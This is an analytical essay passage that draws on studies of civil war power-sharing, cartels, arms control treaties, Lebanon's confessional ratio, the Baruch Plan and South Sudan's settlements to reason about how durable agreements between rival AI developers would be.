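Mueller and Rauh needed matched countries because governments do not share power at random. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* models the decision as a game in which a government offers a rival group a share of power or excludes it, and the group then decides whether to fight. Suppose control of the state is worth 1 to the group and the harm it would suffer from a war is 0.2. If the government excludes the group, it will fight whenever its chance of winning is above 20 per cent. If the government instead offers 40 per cent of the power, but the group only half trusts the offer, the group values it at 0.2 and will fight only if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent.

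The offer can therefore keep the peace with groups whose chances lie between 20 and 40 per cent. Weaker groups get nothing because they are no threat, and stronger ones because they would fight anyway. If groups trusted the offer completely, the upper limit would rise to 60 per cent.

This kind of selection can mislead researchers in either direction. Power-sharing will look less effective than it is if governments mainly use it to placate dangerous groups, and more effective than it is if they mainly exclude those groups for fear of a coup. Wucherpfennig studied 853 ethnic groups between 1946 and 2017 and found that the first error was larger, so ordinary methods understated the peaceful effect of power-sharing by almost 20 per cent. This correction depends on a model that measures a group's strength by its share of the population and considers one challenger at a time. Pospieszna and Schneider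 (2013), in *The Illusion of “Peace through Power-sharing”*, also find that circumstances, particularly how the war ended, influence whether power is shared, but they conclude that power-sharing does not stop wars from recurring.

The same selection would probably occur among AI builders. A builder far behind would have little to bargain with, and one far ahead might refuse to bargain. Most deals would then be made during close races between rivals that feared each other, so even good deals might often fail.

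### What counts as failure

The civil war studies also disagree because they measure different things.

| Study | Period | One case is | It fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartzell and Hoddie | 1945–1999 | A civil war that ended in a negotiated settlement | War resumes |
| Fontana and colleagues | 1989–2016 | A written agreement, often one of several in the same country | Violent conflict resumes within five years |
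| *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements* | 1989–2005 | A peace agreement | A party abandons it or a new agreement replaces it |
| Jarstad and Nilsson | 1989–2004 | A peace agreement | The signatories fight again |
| Mueller and Rauh | 1989–2020 | A month in one country | Political violence kills at least one person |
| Wucherpfennig | 1946–2017 | A year in the life of an ethnic group | The group enters a new conflict that kills at least 25 people in a year |

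In Djibouti, a rebel faction signed an agreement in 2000, kept the peace, and signed another in 2001. The first agreement never failed under Jarstad and Nilsson's rule, but it expired after a year under the rule in *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements*. Hartzell and Hoddie count the Philippines as a success because peace lasted between the government and the rebels who signed in 1996. However, another Muslim rebel group went on fighting, and a monthly count of deaths would include its victims.

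Most of these studies are about whether peace lasted, not whether the parties kept sharing power. South Africa's peace has endured, but the white-led National Party left the unity government in 1996, two years after joining it. Mueller and Rauh use Mozambique's 1992 agreement as an example of how a comprehensive deal can pacify a country, but Frelimo, the governing party when it was signed, has won every election since, amid widespread allegations of fraud. Bell (2018) observes in *Political Power-sharing and Inclusion* that power-sharing can be very effective at reducing violence and still have difficulty developing into a system in which power changes hands peacefully.

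Most of these datasets would count an AI deal as a success if the leading builder quietly took over the whole objective and nobody fought about it. A citizen of Mozambique might reasonably care more about the peace than about how power is shared, but a junior partner in an AI deal would care a great deal about its share.

### Cartels

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of cartels from the nineteenth century onwards and found an average life of about five years. The averages in individual studies range from 3.7 years, for international cartels between the world wars, to 10 years, for Japanese export cartels with government support. Durations also vary widely within each study. In one sample of 42 international cartels that American and European authorities successfully prosecuted in the 1990s, durations clustered at one year and at four to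 six years, with about twice as many cartels in the second group, and a long tail of cartels survived much longer. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990 because a major producer would not cooperate. One in sorbates, which are food preservatives, lasted from 1979 to 1997.

Estimates of how long cartels last depend heavily on method. The 3.7-year average leaves out cartels that were still running when the Second World War interrupted them, and including them raises it to 8.3 years. Leaving them out makes cartels look more fragile, because the longer a cartel lasts, the more likely it is to still be running when a war starts. Another study's averages omit an iodine cartel that lasted 61 years, and including it would raise them by about two years. Cartels also tend to break down and form again, so one researcher may count two short cartels where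 another counts one long cartel with a price war in the middle.

Where price-fixing is illegal, researchers mostly study the cartels that prosecutors caught, and Levenstein and Suslow accept that these may differ from undetected ones. The real average duration would be higher if careful cartels last longer and escape notice, but lower if cartels that give up after a month leave no trace. Academics who choose their own cases tend to favour industries with a long or colourful history. In 19 such industries, the average cartel lasted 14 years, though the median was only six. The De Beers diamond cartel, which went a hundred years before its first breakdown, accounts for some of the difference.

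Levenstein and Suslow leave out cartels run by states, such as OPEC, because their members want political influence and economic stability as well as profit. Governments would bring similar motives to an AI deal, so the five-year average is a better guide to a deal between companies than to one between the United States and China.

### Arms control treaties

For a bargain between governments, arms control is the closer comparison.

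| Treaty | In force | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | 13 | Japan gave notice that it would leave |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970– | 56 so far | Still in force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| SALT I interim agreement on missiles | 1972–1977 | 5 | Expired on schedule |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | The United States withdrew |
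| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975– | 51 so far | Still in force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 | Expired on schedule |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997– | 29 so far | Still in force |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Expired, three years after Russia suspended its participation |

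The five treaties between Washington and Moscow (SALT I, the missile defence treaty, the intermediate-range treaty, START I and New START) have all ended, after an average of 19 years. The three treaties still in force have many members and no expiry date. A treaty with nearly 200 members can continue after one leaves, but a two-party treaty, such as an AI agreement between the United States and China, would end if either party left.

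Nineteen years is still much longer than the average cartel lasts, but the table makes arms control look more durable than it is, because it contains only treaties that came into force. The Baruch Plan never did, and neither did SALT II or START II, which American leaders signed with Soviet leaders in 1979 and Russian leaders in 1993. Some treaties may also last because they require little. The Seabed Treaty has banned nuclear weapons from the ocean floor since 1972, but few governments were eager to put them there. And a treaty can stay in force while its members break it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the start and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

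### From an average to a permanent deal

If settlements last five years on average, it seems easy to work out the odds for a deal that is supposed to last much longer. Assume that a settlement breaks down at a constant rate of 20 per cent a year, however old it is. Its average life is 1/0.2, or five years, and its chance of surviving for t years is

S(t) = e^(−0.2t)

At this rate, a settlement has a 37 per cent chance of lasting five years, about a 14 per cent chance of lasting ten and a 0.005 per cent chance, or one in 22,000, of lasting fifty. Because the risk applies continuously to the surviving settlements, about 18 per cent of those standing at the start of a year fail by the end of it. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, the rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent a year, roughly two hundred times lower.

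The calculation that makes a permanent deal look hopeless assumes that every settlement faces the same risk of failure and that this risk never changes. If that were true of cartels, more would fail in their first year than in any later year, and the number of failures would then decline smoothly, with no second peak.

Imagine instead two kinds of settlement. Nine in ten are fragile and last two years on average. The other one in ten are sturdy and last 32. The overall average is still five years, but the odds look very different:

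| Chance of surviving | Constant risk | Fragile and sturdy mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14% | 8% |
| 50 years | 0.005% | 2% |
| 10 more years, after the first 10 | 14% | 68% |

Fewer settlements last ten years in the mixed case than under constant risk, but more than four hundred times as many last fifty. Under constant risk, a settlement is no safer after ten years than on its first day. In the mixed case, more than nine in ten of the settlements that survive a decade are sturdy, so their members have good reason to trust them.

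These proportions are invented, and nobody has data on enough very old cartels to estimate the real ones. The second peak in the cartel data suggests that risk can also fall and then rise again, which the example leaves out. Levenstein and Suslow find that members sometimes get better at bargaining with each other over time, while outsiders have longer to enter the market and undercut them. A cartel may survive its difficult first year and then fail in its fifth for a different reason.

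Calendar years may be the wrong unit for estimating how long an AI agreement would last. Changing conditions are a main reason cartels break up, and conditions in AI change unusually fast. If AI research produced ten years' worth of ordinary industrial change in one year, an agreement that would have lasted five years elsewhere might last six months.

For a deal intended to be permanent, the average lifespan matters less than whether the risk of failure keeps falling. Any constant risk, however small, eventually leads to failure. But if the yearly failure rate started at 20 per cent and halved every year, the rates would never add up to more than 40 per cent, and about two-thirds of such deals (e^(−0.4) = 0.67) would never fail. Human settlements have trouble achieving such a decline because the parties keep the ability to fight, leave or cheat. A full merger of AI projects might achieve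 it by removing that ability, but a resource split would not.

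## Fixed shares and changing strength

A settlement usually fixes each party's share at signing, and the shares roughly reflect how well each could have done by fighting then. The parties' strength later changes while their shares stay the same, which can create a commitment problem even between parties that were content with the original terms.

### Why the weakening side attacks first

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each, and both would do better with an equal split. But A is growing stronger, and B's chance of winning will soon be only 10 per cent. Fighting will then be worth 80 to A (90 minus the 10 lost in the war), so A will accept nothing less, and a bargain will give B at most 20. B therefore fights now, while fighting is still worth 40 to it.

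A could not credibly promise B more than 20 later, so to keep the peace it has to give B at least 20 now, in a form it cannot take back. If this transfer comes out of the prize itself, it has to be about 22, because less is then left for B to bargain over. These figures assume that B will still bargain well once it is weak. Fighting later would be worth nothing to B, so if a stronger A could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it might offer nothing, and B would need the full 40 in advance.

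Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, modelled this harsher version, in which the rising state makes the demands. The declining state fights early because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". Writers on preventive war often suppose that it fears a later attack, but in Fearon's model no attack would come, because the weaker state would give in. Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its policy threatened the stability of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But the promise would have been worth little, because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there anyway.

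Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in strength has to be to cause a war. Leaving out Powell's small discount for gains that come later, bargaining breaks down when

W_A(later) − W_A(now) > V − [W_A(now) + W_B(now)]

Here V is the value of the prize, and W_A and W_B are what A and B would get by fighting. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two save by not fighting today. In the example, the shift is 80 − 40 = 40 and the saving is 100 − 80 = 20, so A must pay the difference of 20 in advance. If B's chance fell only to 30 per cent, the shift would be 20 and peace would be just possible without a payment.

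The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size, since the two sides can adjust to a slow shift a little at a time. Powell describes an earlier result of Fearon's about bargaining over sources of strength, such as territory. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the weaker side never fights and gives way step by step. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, makes the other side much stronger at once. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, fighting is certain only if the concession raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. A builder that handed over its chips in small batches might thus lose its share gradually and peacefully, but it might fight if asked to hand over a single breakthrough.

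### Lebanon's six-to-five ratio

Lebanon took its present borders in 1920, under French rule, with Christians and Muslims in nearly equal numbers. The government held a census in 1932 and has never held another. The result depended on whether emigrants counted, because most of them were Christian. Jaulin (2009), in *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*, gives the figures:

| Who counts | Christians | Muslims |
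|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Residents, and emigrants who left after August 1924 | 52.5% | 46.3% |
| Residents and all emigrants | 58.5% | 40.4% |

In 1943, as Lebanon approached independence, its head of state, Ayoub Tabet, counted a large number of emigrants in the population and gave Christians 32 seats in parliament and Muslims 22. Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the election. Egypt's prime minister and the French general Georges Catroux agreed on 29 to 24 instead. Britain's representative, Edward Spears, then suggested a ratio of six to five, or 30 seats to 25, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants.

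That summer the Christian leader Bechara al-Khoury and the Muslim leader Riad al-Solh made a wider verbal agreement, the National Pact. Under the pact and the customs that developed around it, the president is a Maronite, from the largest Christian community, the prime minister is a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament is a Shia Muslim. Khoury became president and kept postponing the census. According to Jaulin, he also ruled out changing the ratio because Tabet's attempt had caused such an uproar. The temporary ratio that the Muslim leaders had accepted therefore became permanent.

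Later governments also avoided a full census because Christians feared losing their privileges, according to Country Studies, a reference series from the US Library of Congress. Monthly Magazine's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* reports that by 2006 Muslims made up 64.7 per cent of registered citizens, including those abroad. They had made up 40.4 per cent on the nearest equivalent count in 1932. There is still no official figure because, as an official at the state statistics office says in L'Orient Today's *Christians constitute 19.4 percent of Lebanon's population*, "We are not allowed to do this kind of counting."

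The six-to-five ratio was still in force when civil war broke out in 1975. In October 1989, Lebanese members of parliament meeting in Taif, Saudi Arabia, agreed to give Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats. The Taif Agreement also moved much of the president's power to the cabinet, required the militias to disband and set a goal, without a deadline, of ending sectarian quotas. The war ended a year later, after killing well over 100,000 people.

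### How much the ratio explains

The ratio may have been inaccurate from the start, which is one problem with concluding that it went out of date and caused the war. In a passage that appears in The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*, the political scientist Rania Maktabi argues that Muslims were always a majority and that "there was no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance". Jaulin's figures show near equality among residents in 1932 rather than a Muslim majority. The ratio therefore somewhat favored Christians in 1943, and it came to favor them much more.

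The balance of population also shifted too slowly to fit Powell's argument well. The Muslim share of registered citizens rose by about 24 percentage points in 74 years, or about a third of a point a year, which gives people little reason to fight one year rather than the next.

A faster shift came from outside. After Jordan expelled the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1970 and 1971, thousands of its fighters moved to Lebanon, where a 1969 agreement allowed them to operate. The National Pact did not include them, and the Lebanese army was too weak to control them. Christian parties armed themselves in response, and the war began with clashes between Christian militiamen and Palestinians. Syria's army entered Lebanon in 1976 and fought first the Palestinians and their Lebanese allies, and later Christian forces. Israel invaded in 1978 and again in 1982.

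In February 1976, early in the war, the Christian president, Suleiman Frangieh, proposed equal seats for Christians and Muslims in a plan that Syria had helped to negotiate. Kamal Jumblatt, who led the alliance of Muslim and left-wing parties, rejected the plan as too limited. The factions accepted the same division at Taif more than thirteen years later. The war continued long after the outdated ratio's defenders had offered to give it up, so the ratio can't explain its length. Armed groups with foreign backers explain it better.

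The ratio still gave Jumblatt's alliance a real grievance and helped turn a dispute about Palestinian fighters into one about who should govern Lebanon. Revising it in the 1950s or 1960s, when there were fewer militias to bargain with, would probably have been easier for everybody.

Disagreement about what a share is worth continued after Taif. Christians have held half the seats since the war, which is more than their share of the population, perhaps 40 per cent in the 1990s. But Jaulin cites the political scientist Elizabeth Picard, who points out that under the constituency boundaries of 1992 and 1996, Muslim voters chose most of the Christian members. As a result, Christians could no longer block decisions as a group, even though they kept their seats.

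The two communities still have equal numbers of seats in 2026, and the main dispute is about the weapons of Hezbollah, a Shia party that kept its militia after Taif and built it up with Iranian support. Lebanese leaders have discussed these weapons for twenty years without agreeing how to bring them under state control, and some analysts think that Iran makes the real decisions, according to Arab News' *Hezbollah and Lebanon’s national dialogue* (2026). The government banned Hezbollah's military activities in March. Prime Minister Nawaf Salam has refused to reverse the ban and called the trampling of a Taif poster "high treason", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese PM Calls Hezbollah Protesters’ Insult to Taif Agreement ‘High Treason’* (2026).

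*Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street* (Cruise, 2026) reports that on 1 December the cabinet sent a state-security court a case about a Hezbollah explosives shipment, and Hezbollah responded with four days of road blockades. Yet Nabih Berri, the speaker and Hezbollah's closest Shia ally, kept his own party's ministers in the cabinet. The crisis has therefore divided the Shia parties, so it is more than a quarrel over Christian and Muslim shares.

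The division of power is still disputed, though. Libnanews' *Accord de Taëf* (2026) describes how Lebanese leaders now emphasise different parts of Taif. The Shia cleric Ahmad Kabalan wants a parliament elected without sectarian quotas, while the Christian politician Michel Moawad wants the state to enforce its decisions. If Hezbollah ever bargains away its weapons, an obvious demand would be a larger share of political power for Shia Muslims.

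### When one builder pulls ahead

AI builders could face Lebanon's problem much faster, since the balance of power between them might change more in a few months than Lebanon's population did in decades. Powell's argument is about this kind of shift.

Suppose A and B have agreed on equal weights in a compromise objective, while both still run their own projects. The future is again worth 100, and each would lose 10 if the deal were broken. If A values every extra unit equally, it gains by reopening the deal once its chance of winning passes 60 per cent, because an expected 60 minus the loss of 10 equals its share of 50. Under a 60-40 deal, the party with the larger share would have a threshold of 70 per cent. The threshold is higher for a builder that cares less and less about each extra unit. In Forethought's example of an even split, it is about 92 per cent, even if breaking the deal causes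 no loss.

B may have a reason to break the deal before A does. Suppose B can still go to war or sabotage A's project today, and expects 40 from doing so. If the deal holds, B gets 50. If A pulls ahead, B gets at most 20. B therefore does better by acting now once it thinks A has more than a one-in-three chance of pulling ahead, even if A is still keeping every term of the agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* similarly argues that commitment problems in particular raise the risk of a pre-emptive war between states before one of them develops superintelligence.

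This danger is smaller while nobody knows who will lead. If each builder is equally likely to pull ahead, and the leader will always take 80 and leave 20, each would get 50 on average by waiting, which is better than 40 from a fight today. Once the likely leader becomes clear, its rival loses that reason to wait. A company that falls behind a rival in its own country usually has no lawful way to start such a fight, and would probably lose much of its share without one.

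The leader might not need to change the weights. Somebody has to decide how the AI scores each party's utility, and a leader that controlled the scoring could leave B's weight at 50 per cent while making it have very little effect, much as the Lebanese constituency boundaries did to Christian seats. Critch's shifting weights wouldn't help either, because they follow the accuracy of each party's forecasts and not its strength.

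### Handing over control before the lead appears

In the first example, A could keep the peace by paying B 20 in advance. It is hard to think of a payment that would work between AI builders. Money and chips are no use to B if A later becomes strong enough to seize them. A can't take back what B consumes today, but in Powell's model the most A can give B today is the whole of today's output. If nearly all the value of AI lies in the future, even that would be too little.

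As another remedy, Fearon suggests that the rising side give away some of its strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack it. A leading builder could similarly give its rival chips and a working copy of its best model. This would make the rival stronger instead of merely richer, and might prevent a decisive lead. But the builders would have to keep sharing for as long as both projects continued, and each would still have to pay for its own defences. Powell shows that such costs can cause a war even when the balance is steady, because a state may prefer to try once to remove the threat rather than pay for deterrence forever. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he considered the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely.

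The alternative is for both builders to hand control to a finished joint system while the race is still close. As in any completed merger, there would then be no separate builder that could gain a lead, provided that the system controls the important resources and neither builder can create a rival to it. The joint system may become far stronger than either builder. In Fearon's model, a rising power breaks its promises because it wants more for itself, but a system whose only goal is the agreed compromise would not have that motive.

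This would remove the problem after the handover, but the builders would still face it while building the system. In the example, waiting makes sense for B only if the chance of A pulling ahead before the work is finished stays below one in three. If B expects a victorious A to leave it nothing, the limit falls to one in five. A joint project is therefore a poor remedy if it takes five years and one side might pull ahead in two.

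The meaning of "finished" also matters, because a joint system that runs in A's data centres and that A's engineers can retrain is still partly A's. B would be giving up its own project for something A could take back, which is what the advance payment has to avoid. The final transfer of control could also be a sudden jump in strength of the kind Powell warns about, particularly if one builder has to shut down before the other.

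### Would a builder sure of its lead sign?

A builder that knew it was going to win would reject an equal split, but it could still gain by giving its rival a smaller share of the objective. If A has a 90 per cent chance of winning and would lose 10 by racing, it should accept any share above 80. Even if A is certain to beat B, it gets only 90 from the race, which leaves 10 units to bargain over. The risk of losing control of the AI could also make the loss from racing much larger than 10. A should refuse every deal only if it expects to lose almost nothing by racing and winning, or cares so little about the loss that B's best offer isn't worth the trouble.

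A builder that is sure it will lead later has a further reason to sign if its rival can still hurt it now. In the first example, A gets 40 if B attacks today. If A instead gives B enough to keep the peace, B gets 40 and A gets 60. This bargain is better for A when it is confident in its future, because it then has more to lose from an early war.

For the same reason, B should be wary of A's signature. A builder that expects to pull ahead could agree to equal weights, or even to less than half, if it planned to change them later, and signing would give it time to get ahead. B would learn more about A's intentions by asking for a working copy of A's best model now, or for joint control of the data centres before the next training run, because a builder that intended to break the deal would be much more reluctant to grant either.

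## Who disarms first in nuclear and civil war settlements

A trailing builder might ask for a working copy of the leader's best model before closing its own project, while the leader would rather the project close first. Whoever acts first has to rely on the other's honesty for a while. Most settlements between armed rivals have a similar period between signing and completion, when one side has given up more than the other.

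Taking turns makes the interval safer, up to a point. Suppose A and B share a prize equally on the same terms as before, so that either would gain by attacking once its chance of winning passed 60 per cent. Both start with 100 weapons, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. B can safely give up a third of its weapons, which raises A's chance to 60 per cent. A can then go down to about 44, B to about 30, and so on. But the steps have to shrink as the stockpiles do, and the last one is never safe, because once B has no weapons, A can win with a single one. To reach zero, both sides would have to give up their last weapons at the same moment or hand them to somebody they both trusted.

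### A plan to own the dangerous plants

The United States and the Soviet Union could not take turns disarming in 1946, because only the United States had atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines their negotiations for lessons about later technologies, including AI. In January 1946, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, prepared the American position with five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

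The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police national atomic industries. Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues (1946), in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still have power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. (Scientists thought this was possible at the time, but it isn't.)

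The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a breakdown would leave no country with most of them. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, but everyone would know at once, and others could respond by taking over the plants near them. *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972), reports that the consultants thought the government would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. That delay would give other countries time to react.

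This balance would exist only once the system was complete, and the consultants at first wrote almost nothing about the transition. Acheson's committee insisted that they add a section on it. Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and the Soviet Union had not, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the stages to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants disliked writing distrust of other nations into the plan, but they feared that someone else would do it worse.

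The consultants treated American knowledge separately from American plants and bombs. Knowledge could not be taken back, so the United States would release it in portions, each only when the negotiators or the Authority needed it. The consultants guessed that disclosure might save a dishonest rival a year or so, or perhaps no time at all. The plants and bombs would stay in the United States until late in the process. If the plan collapsed halfway, they wrote, the country would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and Acheson's committee left that decision to the government in a covering letter.

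### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. It also added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and barred the great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

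Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order five days later. Under his draft treaty, members would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, according to a cable the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) sent home that evening. Meanwhile, a committee would consider how to police the ban. Members would also have six months to pass their own laws against violations, a newspaper reported in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. In July, Gromyko added that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

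So each plan required the other side to take the first serious risk. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone had agreed on how to check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Wu notes that the Soviet negotiators themselves recognised that an agreement on controls might never follow. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners while the Americans went on making bombs. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans should be allowed to continue making them.

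The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on what it meant to destroy a bomb. A Soviet amendment in 1947 called for the destruction of all finished and unfinished weapons. The Americans replied that the mechanism mattered less than the nuclear fuel inside it, which somebody could put into a new bomb. The Soviets agreed that the fuel should be kept for peaceful use but would not discuss controlling it separately from destroying the weapons. AI builders could easily have the same argument, because deleting a model leaves behind the chips, the data and the people who know how to train another.

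### The hidden American veto

Baruch's attack on the Security Council veto took up much of the debate, although Zaidi and Dafoe consider that veto strategically almost worthless. If a country broke the treaty and began building bombs, the others could go to war even if it vetoed a resolution. They think the order of the stages gave the United States a more useful, unwritten veto.

One of the Authority's first tasks would have been to survey the world's uranium and thorium, and the Soviet deposits were the biggest unknown. Henry Wallace, then the American commerce secretary, argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. The United States had bombs, factories, bombers and bases around the world. Under the plan, the Soviets would reveal both their research and their uranium, and the Americans would then decide whether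 to continue. If the Americans stopped, they would have lost very little and would know much more about their rival, perhaps including where to bomb.

The idea for the early survey, which Zaidi and Dafoe treat as a central part of Baruch's plan, came before Baruch. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had already made control of raw materials "the first job that the Authority must undertake", because nothing else would work without it. The consultants did not want to trick the Soviet Union, so the hidden veto came more from the two sides' starting positions than from Baruch's hostility. A cautious plan will usually require the side that has only secrets to reveal them before the other side gives up its weapons.

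### Could a better order have saved the plan?

The Soviet position shifted a little. In November 1946, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin to approve a proposal for permanent international inspection, and Stalin agreed two days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the Soviets would accept only periodic visits to declared plants, and most of the commission thought their proposals did almost nothing about hidden ones.

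In December 1946, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, surprising most American planners, and the talks ended without result that November. The number of nuclear bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

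Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe. The two countries were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Some prominent Americans called for such an attack while the United States was the only country with the bomb.

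This seems right, though the evidence is better on the American side because historians have had less access to Soviet records. Forty years later, Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, but he had defended the Soviet position at the time and had some reason to think that nothing could have changed it. If the failure was overdetermined, it is weak evidence against disarming in stages, because even the best-designed stages, which nobody tried, would probably have failed too.

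The episode is better evidence of how a leading country behaves when it overestimates its lead. Bush and a colleague had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. By 1946, many officials believed that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and industry needed for a bomb, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. A country that expects ten more years of monopoly has little reason to trade it away. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a fair bargain would have been easier to find if the two powers had had equal nuclear and conventional forces. AI builders in a close race would have that advantage if they knew the race was close.

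### Why rebels keep their armies

Civil wars usually end with two armed sides, so in principle they could take turns disarming. But the political scientist Barbara Walter argued in "The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement" (1997) that disarmament is the main reason so few of these wars end by agreement. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars. Two states that make peace can each keep an army, but at least one side in a civil war has to give up its own just when it has most to fear. Walter found that talks usually failed unless an outside power promised to protect the parties while they disarmed.

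Those percentages describe the Cold War better than what followed. Warring parties signed 15 settlements between 1975 and the end of the Cold War, and more than 80 in the next decade and a half, according to Johnson (2020), in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*. The problem Walter described persisted, since many of the new settlements broke down. Johnson examined 168 pairings of a government and a rebel group that had signed a settlement. The fighting between the two stopped within six months and stayed stopped for five years in only 72 of these pairings (43 per cent).

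Walter's later model treats disarmament as equally costly to both sides and the outcome of the election that follows as a matter of chance. Johnson objects that governments have the advantage in both. A government may stand its soldiers down but keeps its army, while the rebels lose bargaining power with every unit they disband. The government also controls the budget and often the election. Rebels who can see that they will lose have a reason to go back to war while they still can, even if the government has kept every promise, which Johnson calls pre-emptive defection. In Angola, the peace process was on schedule in 1992 when the first-round results favoured the president, and the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi returned to war.

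If this is right, promises that expire at the first election should do little good. Johnson estimates that an average conflict has a 58 per cent chance of ending after a settlement with no power-sharing. With a temporary coalition government, the chance falls to 22 per cent. With constitutional guarantees that outlast the election, such as reserved seats or a minority veto, it is 94 per cent.

Sharing command of the armies also matters more than merging them, because rebel soldiers who take orders from the other side's generals no longer protect the people they fought for. A settlement that puts rebel soldiers into the national army without giving their leaders any of the top posts has an estimated 29 per cent chance of ending the conflict. Adding those posts raises the estimate to 82 per cent. About half the settlements merged troops, but fewer than a fifth shared command.

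The effect of the guarantees is probably smaller than these differences suggest. Of the 16 African settlements Johnson lists as examples, all eight with constitutional guarantees succeeded and all eight with temporary ones failed. But one of the successes is Angola's 2002 settlement, which the rebels signed weeks after the army had killed their leader, Savimbi. They had already lost the war, so the guarantees may have contributed little to that success.

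Hoddie and Hartzell put more emphasis on carrying out the terms, having found that peace lasted better when the parties finished the military provisions. They argue that finishing them is convincing evidence of sincerity, partly because a leader has to overcome opposition from followers who wanted to keep fighting. The two accounts are compatible, since rebel leaders should be more willing to complete a merger if they will help command the merged force. But they have different implications for a deal that is falling behind schedule. On Hoddie and Hartzell's view, the parties should push on to completion, while Johnson's argument suggests that pushing rebels to disarm faster, with no guarantee of what comes afterwards, could restart the war.

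### South Sudan's unfinished army

South Sudan has tried more than one sequence for disarmament. Its civil war began in 2013 between forces loyal to President Salva Kiir and forces loyal to Riek Machar, the former vice-president. A 2015 agreement made Machar vice-president again and let both men keep their own troops temporarily. Machar returned to Juba, the capital, in April 2016 with more than a thousand soldiers. By July the two forces were fighting in the city, and Machar fled.

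South Sudan's agreement of September 2018 was meant to avoid a repeat. The parties would first train a joint force of 83,000 and then form a unity government, all within eight months. They extended the deadline twice and formed the government in February 2020 without the force. The first joint units did not graduate until August 2022. Many of their members had no weapons, which the government blamed on a UN arms embargo, and few were deployed. In September 2024, with much of the agreement still not carried out, the leaders postponed the country's first election to December 2026.

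In March 2025, after a militia from Machar's ethnic group overran an army base, the government put him under house arrest, and his party declared the agreement over. Prosecutors charged him with murder and treason that September. By early 2026, government and opposition troops were fighting in Jonglei state.

Sharing offices was easy and came first. Merging the armies was harder, and once the offices were filled, Kiir had little reason to hurry because he already controlled the existing army. Machar was living in a capital that Kiir's soldiers controlled. The order of these steps was not the only problem, since the country was also short of money and both sides had splintered. But AI builders would face the same temptation to appoint a joint board in the first month and put off dealing with the chips.

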